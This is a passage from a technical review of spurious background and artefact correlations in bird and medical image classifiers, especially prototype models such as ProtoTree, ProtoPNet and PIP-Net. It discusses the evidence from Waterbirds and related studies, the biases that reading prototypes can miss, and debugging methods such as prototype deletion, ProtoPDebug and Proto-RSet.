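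Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with standard training. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On the test images, average accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the rare combinations hardly affect it. A model that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95%. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

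Perfect accuracy on rare training images is no evidence that a model has learned to ignore the background, because a large network can memorize 56 exceptions and still use the background for new photographs. A test of the leaf node should use catbird photographs that were not in the training set.

Waterbirds is a different task from the foliage case, though the two are similar enough that people may confuse them. A Waterbirds model chooses between two broad classes, and every water scene helps with the same choice, whereas ProtoTree's foliage node separates only two species. Sagawa and colleagues set the 95% correlation in Waterbirds themselves, but the correlation between foliage and catbirds comes from real photographs and is unknown. Waterbirds models also train on pasted birds, so they can adapt to the editing, which a ProtoTree trained on ordinary photographs cannot do.

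A poor score on Waterbirds would therefore not confirm the foliage finding. The dataset is more useful for testing the search procedure. Someone could train a ProtoTree on it and check whether they can find the known background cue by reading the displayed patches.

### Background effects on classifiers of 200 species

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about the original task in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained classifiers on the ordinary photographs of all 200 species, then tested them on the same species with Waterbirds backgrounds. For the models below, they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the last layer. They blackened the backgrounds using outlines predicted by another network. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

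| Model | Original photograph | Original, background blackened | Waterbirds image | Waterbirds image, background blackened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 86.6% | 78.6% | 55.8% | 67.1% |
| ConvNeXt, base | 88.0% | 77.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| ViT, base | 89.2% | 87.7% | 76.7% | 83.0% |
| ViT, large | 89.8% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 85.6% |

All four models lost between 9 and 31 percentage points of accuracy when the background changed. They recovered some of it when the researchers blacked out the Waterbirds scenery, so the pasted scenes reduced accuracy more than having no scene. These results are consistent with the models using the background to identify species.

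However, part of the loss probably comes from the editing. Blackening the background should produce nearly the same picture whether the bird came from the original photograph or from Waterbirds, but the base ConvNeXt scored 77.5% on the blackened originals and 68.5% on the blackened Waterbirds images. If both sets contain the same birds, as the construction of Waterbirds implies, this 9-point gap cannot come from the scenery. It may come from damage at the bird's edges or from less accurate outlines, since the network that predicted the outlines did worse on Waterbirds. The 22-point loss for that model therefore probably overstates the effect of the background. For the large ViT, the gap was 3 points and the loss was 9.

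The losses may also understate the effect of a mismatched background, because Aniraj and colleagues report a single accuracy for the whole Waterbirds test set. Half of the birds in that set appear against scenery that suits their broad class, such as a tern over the ocean. Separate figures for matching and mismatched scenes would have provided the same control that Xiao and colleagues used.

Training the whole network raised the base ConvNeXt's accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.0% to 76.2%, but lowered the base ViT's from 76.7% to 68.4%. The ViT's accuracy on the original photographs hardly changed, rising from 89.2% to 89.4%, so someone who checked only ordinary test accuracy would have missed that the model had become much more sensitive to backgrounds.

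Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, found a similar weakness in image search. They trained networks on half of the 200 species to place photographs of the same species close together, then tested them on the other half. They used a standard retrieval score, which is higher when the nearest photographs show the same species. Replacing the test backgrounds with stock images of plain colors, objects and abstract patterns lowered the score from 18–21% to 11–13%, depending on the training method, a relative loss of about 40%. Kobs and Hotho suggest that the networks had used habitat to tell water birds from land birds.

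Their comparison doesn't control for editing either. Networks trained on randomly replaced backgrounds still lost 3 to 4 points when the test backgrounds changed, compared with 7 to 8 points for the ordinary networks. Those networks had little reason to rely on the background, so much of their loss may be due to imperfect cutting and pasting. If so, about half of the ordinary networks' loss would be due to their reliance on the background.

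These experiments make it quite likely that a classifier trained on the bird photographs uses backgrounds to some extent. None of them tested ProtoTree, and an average over 200 species is weak evidence about one node. ProtoTree's foliage node may use the background, but checking this would require photographs edited to test that node.

### When habitat is legitimate evidence

Birdwatchers also use habitat, because a small brown bird in a reed bed is more likely to be one species than another. Aniraj and colleagues note that computer vision researchers long considered context useful because it can separate categories that otherwise look the same. Whether reliance on foliage is a defect depends on the task, where people will use the model, and how the model combines foliage with the bird's visible features.

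The last of these is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let $b$ be the bird's appearance and $f$ the presence of foliage. If appearance and foliage are independent within each species, the odds of a tern against a catbird are

$$\frac{P(\text{tern} \mid b, f)}{P(\text{catbird} \mid b, f)} = \frac{P(\text{tern})}{P(\text{catbird})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{tern})}{P(b \mid \text{catbird})} \times \frac{P(f \mid \text{tern})}{P(f \mid \text{catbird})} .$$

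Suppose that both species are equally common and that the bill and wings favor a tern by 100 to 1. In the invented counts, foliage was visible behind 2 of 30 terns and 21 of 30 catbirds, so it favors a catbird by 10.5 to 1. The combined odds are still about 9.5 to 1 for a tern. A birdwatcher who clearly sees a tern on a leafy branch will be surprised by the branch but still call the bird a tern.

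A foliage node in a ProtoTree splits only on how well the image matches its prototype, so it does not weigh the evidence this way. If its two branches lead straight to a catbird and a tern, foliage can decide between them even when the bill is clearly visible.

The strength of the habitat evidence also varies between places. The ratio of 10.5 to 1 comes from a collection of internet photographs, which partly reflects what people like to photograph. A camera fixed beside a wooded marsh might record foliage behind 21 of 30 catbirds and 15 of 30 terns. The ratio would then be only 1.4 to 1, and a model that had learned the first ratio would be far too confident.

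For some tasks, a model should not use habitat even if its correlation with species is stable. A survey of birds that have moved into new habitats needs a model that can recognize a catbird where catbirds do not usually live. A model that relies on foliage will tend to miss those birds. In the product searches that Kobs and Hotho discuss, a customer who photographs a bicycle against a brick wall wants to find the same bicycle, not other pictures of brick walls.

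A domain expert may reasonably decide to keep a background cue. Enouen and Galhotra leave this choice to the expert, who may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will work well in practice. The expert should still know how often the cue misleads the model, which is another reason to measure accuracy by group.

Bird classifiers may benefit little from keeping the background. Kobs and Hotho's networks did about as well on ordinary photographs after training on random backgrounds as after normal training, and slightly better with three of the five training methods. The background seems to matter more for the broad classes that Xiao and colleagues studied. Their normally trained models classified about 35% of the photographs correctly with the original background but not with a random one.

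Using habitat as a cue is easiest to defend when the visible parts of the bird leave its species in doubt, as with two similar flycatchers or a distant silhouette. A Gray Catbird and a Black Tern differ in the shape of their wings, bill and tail, so a clear photograph should contain enough information to tell them apart without the leaves. If tests with the edited photographs confirmed that the model uses foliage to distinguish them, most people who wanted a species classifier would have good reason to call that a defect.

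## Biases that reading the prototypes can miss

A ProtoTree whose patches all show only bills, wings and plumage is mildly reassuring, but it could still rely on a spurious correlation that none of the patches shows. The photographs could also contain spurious correlations that this particular tree does not use.

### Cues that have no patch of their own

Lighting, camera type and file compression affect the whole photograph, so no rectangle can show them separately from the bird. If most of the tern photographs came from one photographer who saved files at low quality, compression traces would be on the birds' wings as well as on the water. A prototype that responded to those traces could still display a wing.

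Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, planted such a cue in the bird photographs. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their images as JPEG files at 20% quality, which discards fine detail. They trained ProtoPNets with three underlying networks and tested each model twice, once with photographs of the same 100 species compressed, as in training, and once with no photographs compressed. The table also gives the accuracy of ProtoPNets that they trained and tested on ordinary photographs.

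| Underlying network | No compression in training or testing | Same species compressed in training and testing | Compression in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

With the cue in place, the models were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones, probably because compression rules out half of the species. A developer who checked only test accuracy would have seen an improvement.

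When the test images were not compressed, the entire drop in accuracy came from the 100 species whose training images had been compressed, because the photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests. All species have similar numbers of test photographs, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by about twice the overall drop, or 63 to 72 points.

The displayed patches did not reveal this. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the prototypes and their matches showed similar parts of birds, as a person would expect. But when they replaced a compressed photograph with the original, the match score dropped sharply, and different prototypes often had the highest scores. They selected these examples and do not report an average drop, so the accuracies are stronger evidence. Compression at 20% quality is fairly heavy, and someone who zoomed in on both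 versions might notice a difference, but nothing in the patches would prompt them to do so.

ProtoTree was not part of the experiment, but it compares the same kind of latent patches and has a strict test for presence. Suppose that compression changes each of the 256 numbers for a wing by 0.05, and that the wing would otherwise match its prototype perfectly. The distance becomes

$$\sqrt{256 \times 0.05^2} = 0.8 ,$$

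which is above the limit of about 0.69, so greedy routing would treat the wing as absent.

Displaying a prototype as a patch helps only if the patches that are similar to the model are the same ones that look similar to people. The compression experiment shows that two patches can look alike to a person but be far apart for the model. The reverse also happens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that noise too faint for people to notice could make a ProtoPNet match one bird's head to another bird's stomach. Training rewards latent patches that help separate the species, whether or not they correspond to anything people notice. Nauta and colleagues saw a milder mismatch in ProtoTree, where they could not always tell why the model rated a photograph as very similar to a prototype.

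Once someone suspects compression, they can easily test for it by saving the test photographs at several quality settings and checking whether the decision paths change. They can do the same with brightness and color balance, and can compare camera types across species if the files still record them. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained models with a 50% chance of compressing each image, whatever the species. Accuracy on the two test sets then differed by less than 2 points, although some match scores still changed. This remedy also requires someone to have thought of compression.

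### Rules about what is missing

A photograph of a Black Tern reaches its end node partly because the tree detects no foliage in it. The explanation shows this check as a patch of foliage from a training photograph, marked as absent. The tree needs no prototype for the sky or water behind the tern, so someone who searched the tree for patches of water might find none, even though the prediction depends on the tern's surroundings.

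In the invented results for edited photographs, changing the background affected the tern even more than the catbird. A reader who looked only for background prototypes marked as present would find the problem for the catbird but miss it for the tern.

"Absent" also covers more situations than the displayed patch suggests. A leaf that is brown, blurred or badly lit may be too far from the prototype to count as present. Similarly, the path to the Scarlet Tanager requires that a black stripe near the eye be absent, but a bird with that stripe could pass the test if it faced away from the camera or a twig covered its head. If people mostly photographed one species from behind, the tree could learn pose as a spurious cue while the prototype showed only an eye stripe.

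Every ProtoTree, even after pruning, has one path that goes left at every node. With greedy routing, a photograph that matches none of the prototypes on this path follows it to the leaf at the end. If that leaf predicted Black Tern, the tree might classify a picture of empty sky as a Black Tern.

Nauta and colleagues count these negative associations as an advantage because they reduce the number of prototypes and, in their view, better mimic human reasoning. Using them to find biases requires reading both branches. For each background prototype, it helps to list the species on the left and look for surroundings that their training photographs share. For a prototype that shows part of a bird, it helps to check how often that part is hidden or out of focus in the photographs of the species on the left.

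### Cues mixed with features of the bird

A latent patch over a catbird's wing may also carry information about nearby leaves. If the display shows mostly gray feathers, a reader will reasonably mark the prototype as "bird" and leave it off the list of suspected background cues.

The distance formula shows how such a mixture could affect a prediction. Suppose, for simplicity, that some of the 256 numbers describe the wing and the rest describe the leaves. The squared differences add up, so if the wing alone accounts for a distance of 0.5 and the leaves alone for 0.1, the total is

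$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.51 ,$$

and the probability of going right is 0.60. If the same catbird sits over water and the second part rises to 0.6, the total distance is 0.78 and the probability is 0.46. Greedy routing now sends the bird left at what looks like a wing test, although its wing has not changed.

Mixtures also occur in methods that do not use prototypes. Vitry and colleagues, who split a network's features into "concepts", found one for autumn foliage that occasionally included a bird's wing whose camouflage resembled the texture of leaves. Another concept, for coastlines, often included the boundary between a bird and the sea behind it. A reader could easily make both mistakes too, so the background-replacement test is also worth running on some of the prototypes marked as "bird", especially those that affect many predictions.

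### What another training run might use

A tree can reveal only the correlations it learned to use in its own training run. One run might produce a tree that separates the catbird from the tern by foliage, and another run a tree that separates them by the shape of the bill. The two trees could be equally accurate. Someone who read only the second might wrongly conclude that the backgrounds were balanced, even though both trees learned from equally biased photographs.

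This could easily happen with a model as small as ProtoTree, which has about one prototype per species and so can include few redundant cues. If plumage tests already separate two species, the tree does not need a node for the water behind one of them, even if the water is strongly correlated with that species. The five trees that Nauta and colleagues trained had similar accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and nearly the same number of prototypes, but they may still have used different cues.

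Results from Waterbirds suggest that the cues a search finds can vary considerably between training runs. Vitry and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten random seeds, which set the random choices in training. Their method regularly flagged dense vegetation and open water, but it flagged autumn foliage in only about half of the runs and coastlines in about a fifth. Some of this variation may come from how the method splits features into concepts, so the classifiers themselves may have differed less.

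If these rates applied to ProtoTrees and the runs were independent, five trees would all miss a cue like autumn foliage about 3% of the time and one like coastlines 33% of the time. Bringing the second figure below 5% would take 14 trees and require reading about 2,800 patches, more than in a ProtoPNet. Trees that start from the same pretrained network may also inherit the same preferences, so some of the runs should use a different network or different cropping.

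Counting foliage, water and other surroundings directly is a more reliable way to check the data for bias, because the counts do not depend on what any model learned. Reading several trees is a good way to decide what to count, and a cue found in only one of them is still worth counting.

### Recognizing that a cue is irrelevant

A reader may see exactly what a prototype matches and still not realize that relying on it is a problem. A Black Tern has a black head in breeding plumage, but in winter much of its head is white. If most training photographs were taken in the breeding season, a prototype for the black head would seem sensible to most people. A birder would be more likely to ask how the model handles terns in winter.

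Participants in studies of prototype models often misjudged the matches even with birds, a fairly easy subject because almost everyone can tell a bird from a leaf. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the difficulty to be more serious in medical imaging, where people are less able to spot a flawed explanation and may be using the model to learn about a disease. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. A prototype in such a model might show an ordinary piece of bone, and a radiologist would suspect a problem only if they knew how images from different scanners look.

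### Whether post-hoc explanations find unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of trained networks could reveal a cue that the user did not know about. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds; none were prototype models. To bias a model, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

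To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model biased if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the class associated with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% did. Counting switched predictions would also work for the edited photographs of terns among leaves.

The researchers tried four saliency methods and scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the cue, where 1 means identical. For the tag on the hand X-rays, maps from the biased model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which would be a realistic cue in bird photography because long lenses often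 blur what is behind a perched bird.

A person who does not know the cue may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations for such images do not reliably warn of a problem. Their evidence for the saliency methods is less clear than this suggests. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between heat maps from the biased and normal models was as low as 0.35, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the difference would not reveal the cue, and someone checking a model rarely has an unbiased version to compare it with.

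They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The biased model's median rating was 4 without explanations. Each of the three types of explanation lowered it to 3, the midpoint of the scale, among people who had not been warned about spurious cues. It fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw an explanation based on named concepts.

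Prototypes have one advantage here. They are drawn from the training photographs, so nobody has to choose a test image that contains the cue. This would help with a tag or a leaf, but probably much less with blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, were more optimistic. They trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models for each of three artificial cues in simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a biased model. With heat maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset and about 99% or more on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that did not contain the cue, where people could see no obvious sign of it.

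The explanations therefore contained information that people could not see. However, the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same cue, so someone had to know the cue to train it. The classifier would not help a person who had one bird model and no idea what might be wrong with it.

Explanations based on named concepts, the type that worked best in the user study, can also be misleading. They usually rely on a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to recognize a concept such as "horse" from the numbers inside a network. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing its concept. They then trained a new probe to recognize these mistakes, without showing it any real examples of the concept. Across 148 concepts, the new probes recognized the original concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81%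 for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. So an accurate probe for "foliage" might respond mostly to perched songbirds, which would make it a poor test of whether a model uses leaves.

### Ranking concepts by the model's own mistakes

Vitry and colleagues' method looks for suspicious concepts without using background labels. It needs a finished classifier and an *audit set*, a separate collection of images with ordinary class labels.

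The method first cuts up the images that the classifier assigned to one class, such as "waterbird", and runs the pieces through the network. It then breaks the resulting features into a small number of concepts, ten per class for the Waterbirds dataset. Concepts can be added but not subtracted, which tends to separate the features into recognizable parts such as plumage or waves.

The next step uses the classifier's mistakes. Consider a waterbird on land that the model calls a landbird. The photograph already contains the bird's bill and wings, so what the model lacks is probably water. The method calculates how the features would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, moves them in that direction, and checks which concepts appear. For a landbird that the model calls a waterbird, it checks which concepts disappear. The score for concept $k$ is

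$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E^{k}_{\text{FN}} + E^{k}_{\text{FP}}\right).$$

Here $E^{k}_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed waterbirds in which the concept appears, minus the share in which it disappears. $E^{k}_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of landbirds wrongly called waterbirds in which it disappears, minus the share in which it appears. If a concept appears in 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and disappears in 12 of 20 landbirds wrongly called waterbirds, with no changes in the other direction, its score is (0.75 + 0.60) / 2, or about 0.68. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

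On Waterbirds, the concepts above this threshold mostly showed background. To test whether they affected predictions, the researchers removed them from the features of each test image without retraining the network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts left worst-group accuracy at 43.7%, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed. Worst-group accuracy was still well below the 87 to 93% of methods that use background labels and retrain some or all of the network, though those figures come from a larger network.

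This ranking has an advantage over reading patches because it depends on how a concept affects mistakes, not on what the concept looks like. If a concept's patches show wings but it actually responds to compression, it could still get a high score. A person would then have to work out why, because the method also explains its concepts with example patches.

The results depend heavily on the audit set. It must contain the cue, since the method cannot find a concept for water in photographs that show none. It must also contain enough informative mistakes, such as waterbirds on land that the model misclassifies. These are rare if class and background are as strongly correlated in the audit set as in the training set. Vitry and colleagues say this is true of their Waterbirds audit set, but they took it from the validation set, which in the standard version of Waterbirds has half of each class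 on each background. If they used the standard version, the test was easier than their description suggests.

In another experiment, on handwritten digits, each digit usually appeared in a particular color. Removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Vitry and colleagues think color and shape were too entangled to remove one without the other. The method also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, which was usually gray, perhaps because the model treated gray as a default and hardly encoded it. For the same reason, the method could miss a bias if the model recognized terns by the lack of foliage.

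The method would be difficult to apply to the original 200 species because a ProtoTree misclassifies only about five test photographs per species, far too few for a stable score.

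## Removing a background prototype and checking the result

If edited photographs and a comparison by group confirm that a prototype relies on foliage, the developer can delete the prototype, retrain the model with feedback about its prototypes, switch to another model that fits the data about as well, or change the training photographs. Deleting the prototype is quickest, but there may be nothing useful in the model to replace it.

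### Deleting the prototype

In a model that adds up points, deleting a prototype means setting its weights to zero. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues tried this on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs (*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, 2023). About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain colored calibration patches, but none of those of malignant lesions do, so a model can learn that a colored patch means "benign".

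The researchers used existing outlines of the colored patches to find 43 prototypes that often matched a patch. They set the weights of these prototypes to zero without retraining the model. To test whether the model relied on the patches, they pasted some into photographs of malignant lesions. The table shows the share of photographs that each version of the model classified correctly.

| Test photographs | Original model | Prototypes disabled |
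|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a colored patch | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The original model classified most malignant lesions as benign when a patch was pasted beside them, and disabling the prototypes removed nearly all of this effect. The remaining difference, between 69.3% and 65.7%, is about 13 of the 361 malignant photographs. Other prototypes may still respond to the patches, or the pasting itself may have affected the model.

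Deletion probably worked well here because half of the benign photographs had no patch, so the model also had to learn what benign lesions look like. In benign photographs with a patch, the model found an average of 2.6 relevant prototypes after deletion, down from 13.6, but those few were enough.

Removing prototypes worked less well for hip fractures. In a PIP-Net trained on X-rays from a Dutch hospital, 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted toward a fracture matched only one type of view, which emergency room staff take when a patient cannot move. After Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the model gave both "fracture" and "no fracture" a score of zero for about half of the X-rays with that view. This counts as abstaining, which is safer than guessing. But a radiologist would have to read those X-rays without the model's help, and immobile patients are especially likely to have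 a fracture.

Both of these problems have only two classes, and PIP-Net may not work as well on harder medical tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that a PIP-Net trained on chest X-rays with 14 labels gave meaningful predictions for only two of them. Geerdink (2025), who also worked on the hip study, writes that how well PIP-Net works in practice and fits into medical workflows remains unexplored.

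A ProtoTree has no weights to set to zero. If the developer removed the foliage test and sent every photograph down the right branch, all the terns that reached that node would be classified as catbirds. Merging the two end nodes would give each species a probability of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The developer therefore needs to replace the foliage test with a different one.

### Why the cue can survive or return

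Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deleting a prototype can fail. The remaining prototypes may partly encode the same cue, as when ProtoPNet encoded a yellow square across all its stop-sign prototypes. The model may also have relied on the cue so heavily that it performs poorly without it.

Enouen and Galhotra found signs that a Post-hoc CBM relied heavily on spurious concepts. This type of model scores each photograph for named concepts such as "forest" or "hooked beak" and predicts the class from those scores. When users removed the concepts they considered spurious, the model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. The same procedure raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the Post-hoc CBM lost accuracy because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and missed many useful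 features of the birds.

Retraining on the same photographs can bring the cue back, because using the background still improves accuracy on them. The Post-hoc CBM's five main concepts for landbirds originally included "forest" and "tree". After users removed the spurious concepts and Enouen and Galhotra retrained the last layer, "bamboo" was among the top five. In a model that separated cats from dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" among the main concepts for cats, and both are signs that a photograph was taken indoors.

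These replacements are easy to spot because the concepts have names. They could be harder to spot in PIP-Net, where retraining also changes the underlying network. A prototype that matched a wing could start matching a wing with leaves beside it, even if its displayed patch hardly changed. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy was 72.5% after removal and ordinary retraining, so retraining seems to have undone most of the small gain from removal.

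### Retraining with patches to forget and keep

Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to stop a ProtoPNet from relearning a cue. For each prototype, the user looks at the training photographs that match it most strongly, five in the bird experiments and ten in a chest X-ray experiment. If a match shows a spurious cue, the program cuts out the box containing 95% of the prototype's response and adds it to a set of forbidden patches. The user can also mark good matches to add to a set of patches to keep.

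The developer then retrains the model with two terms added to its usual training error. If $\text{act}(p, q)$ is ProtoPNet's match score between a prototype $p$ and a latent patch $q$, the forgetting term is

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}^y,\ f\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_y} \text{act}(p, f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $\mathcal{F}_y$ contains the latent patches of its forbidden cut-outs. For each class, the term penalizes the strongest match between any prototype and any forbidden patch. If the squared distance between them is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.4. Increasing it to 1 lowers the penalty to about 0.7.

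The remembering term works in the opposite direction:

$$\ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}^y,\ u\,\in\,\mathcal{V}_y} \text{act}(p, u).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_y$ contains the patches to keep for class $y$. Training minimizes the total error, so the minus sign rewards a higher score for the weakest match. One drawback is that the term covers every pair of prototype and patch, so if a user approves a bill and a wing for the same species, it can pull the bill prototype toward the wing.

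The total error is

$$\ell + \lambda_f\,\ell_{\text{for}} + \lambda_r\,\ell_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\ell$ is ProtoPNet's usual error and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the strength of the two terms. After retraining, the user inspects all the prototypes again, and the process repeats until none of them shows a spurious cue. The forgetting term remains in place, so a prototype that returns to a forbidden patch is penalized again.

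A user can forbid a patch for one species or for all of them. If foliage is forbidden only for catbirds, the model could still use it to separate other species. However, the feedback depends on the displayed box, so if a box around some leaves also contains part of a wing, the forgetting term will penalize using the wing too.

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species. They added colored squares to the training photographs of three species, a different color for each, and left the test photographs unchanged. With one forbidden patch per color, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, did not reach that level even with an outline of the relevant pixels for every training photograph. But ProtoPDebug occasionally used the water instead, which nobody had forbidden.

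A test on natural backgrounds used five species whose backgrounds seemed to affect ProtoPNet most. The first model had prototypes that showed branches for two of the species and sky for another. After a user forbade the branches, one of those two species got a prototype that showed a chain. The user accepted all ten prototypes after two rounds of corrections.

The average F1 score on test photographs with shuffled backgrounds rose from 0.56 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model identifies with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Most of the improvement came from one species, whose score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, while another species' score fell slightly. The share of the prototypes' responses that fell on relevant areas rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.88. This measure is less independent of the corrections than the F1 score because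 it uses the same kind of heat map that guided them.

Bontempelli and colleagues also trained a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images came from two collections, and earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on them relied on differences in how the images had been made or labeled. Four rounds of debugging raised the model's F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from other collections. This is a large improvement, but the corrected model was probably still poor. If the score refers to finding COVID-19, a model that called every test image positive would have scored 0.51.

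### Switching to another model that fits almost as well

Retraining can take hours and may not remove the prototype. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a large set of models in advance and let the user choose among them. A *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose error is close to the lowest possible. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps a ProtoPNet's network and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights that convert match scores into points.

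If $w^*$ is the list of weights with the lowest training error and $\theta$ is the highest error the developer will accept, the set contains every list of weights $w$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top} H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*).$$

The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the error $\ell$ rises as the weights move away from the best ones. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues allowed the error to be 10% above its minimum. The formula approximates the error with a smooth bowl, so the set of models within this limit is an ellipsoid. To delete prototype $j$, the program searches the ellipsoid for a model with $w_j = 0$. If there is none, it reports that the prototype cannot be removed without exceeding the error limit.

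The smallest increase in error from deleting prototype $j$ follows from the same formula:

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

In an invented example, two prototypes each have a weight of 1. The lowest error is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55, so the error can rise by at most 0.05. The diagonal entries of $H$ are 0.5. If the two prototypes carry unrelated information, the other entries are zero, and deleting one prototype raises the error by 0.25, so the program keeps both. If they carry nearly the same information, with other entries of 0.45, the program can delete one and increase the weight of the other from 1 to 1.9, which raises the error by only 0.0475.

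Deleting a background prototype is useful if the remaining prototype responds to the bird's bill. But if both prototypes respond to foliage, the deletion succeeds because the remaining one can replace the deleted one, and the bias hardly changes. Donnelly and colleagues show a case in which deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. They present this as a change in the model's reasoning, but it is also a good reason to inspect any prototype whose weight rises after a deletion.

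A blocked removal can also be misleading. In a model that classified skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues removed nine of ten prototypes that seemed redundant or did not focus on the lesion. Accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway and repeated the other deletions, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning about accuracy was correct, but it does not show that the prototype was medically relevant. Proto-RSet measures error on training images that contain the spurious cue, so it may block the removal of the prototype the model relies on most.

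### Testing Proto-RSet with users

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes. They had added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, and 27 prototypes clearly focused on a square. Fifty-one people recruited online removed prototypes that they thought showed a square. The researchers excluded 20 participants who found at most two of the 27 clear examples or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares.

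The other 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average. The researchers then used four methods to apply each participant's choices and measured accuracy on photographs without squares.

| Method | Average computing time | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalize the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
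| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

The numbers after the ± sign are standard deviations. Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and gave much more consistent results, but it did not make the model more accurate on photographs without squares. It cannot teach the network new features of the birds, because it only changes the weights of existing prototypes. If a user's deletions leave no acceptable model, Proto-RSet can add randomly chosen patches from the training photographs as new prototypes, but some of these may also show background.

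The study provides little evidence of how well people find spurious cues, because it excluded participants who found very few. Colored squares are also much easier to recognize as spurious than foliage, which is sometimes reasonable for a bird model to use.

Donnelly and colleagues compared how well the methods follow feedback, using the feedback of one participant who had found all 27 clear examples. Afterward, 6.3% of the ProtoPDebug model's prototypes still focused mainly on a square, compared with 0.5% for Proto-RSet. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the models had different numbers of prototypes; the counts were 21 and 7. The participant had not marked the seven that remained in the Proto-RSet model, and marking them would have removed them. ProtoPDebug can't guarantee removal, because its forgetting term only penalizes unwanted matches. The comparison covers one person's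 feedback on one model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Proto-RSet requires a model that adds up weighted match scores, so it does not apply to ProtoTree. A developer could use the same idea by training several trees and choosing one that separates the catbird from the tern by the bill. That would take longer, and the other trees might use foliage too.

### Reweighting and altering the training photographs

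Enouen and Galhotra developed CBDebug to change what the model learns from its training photographs. Like deletion, it needs a list of unwanted concepts as feedback, which it uses in three steps.

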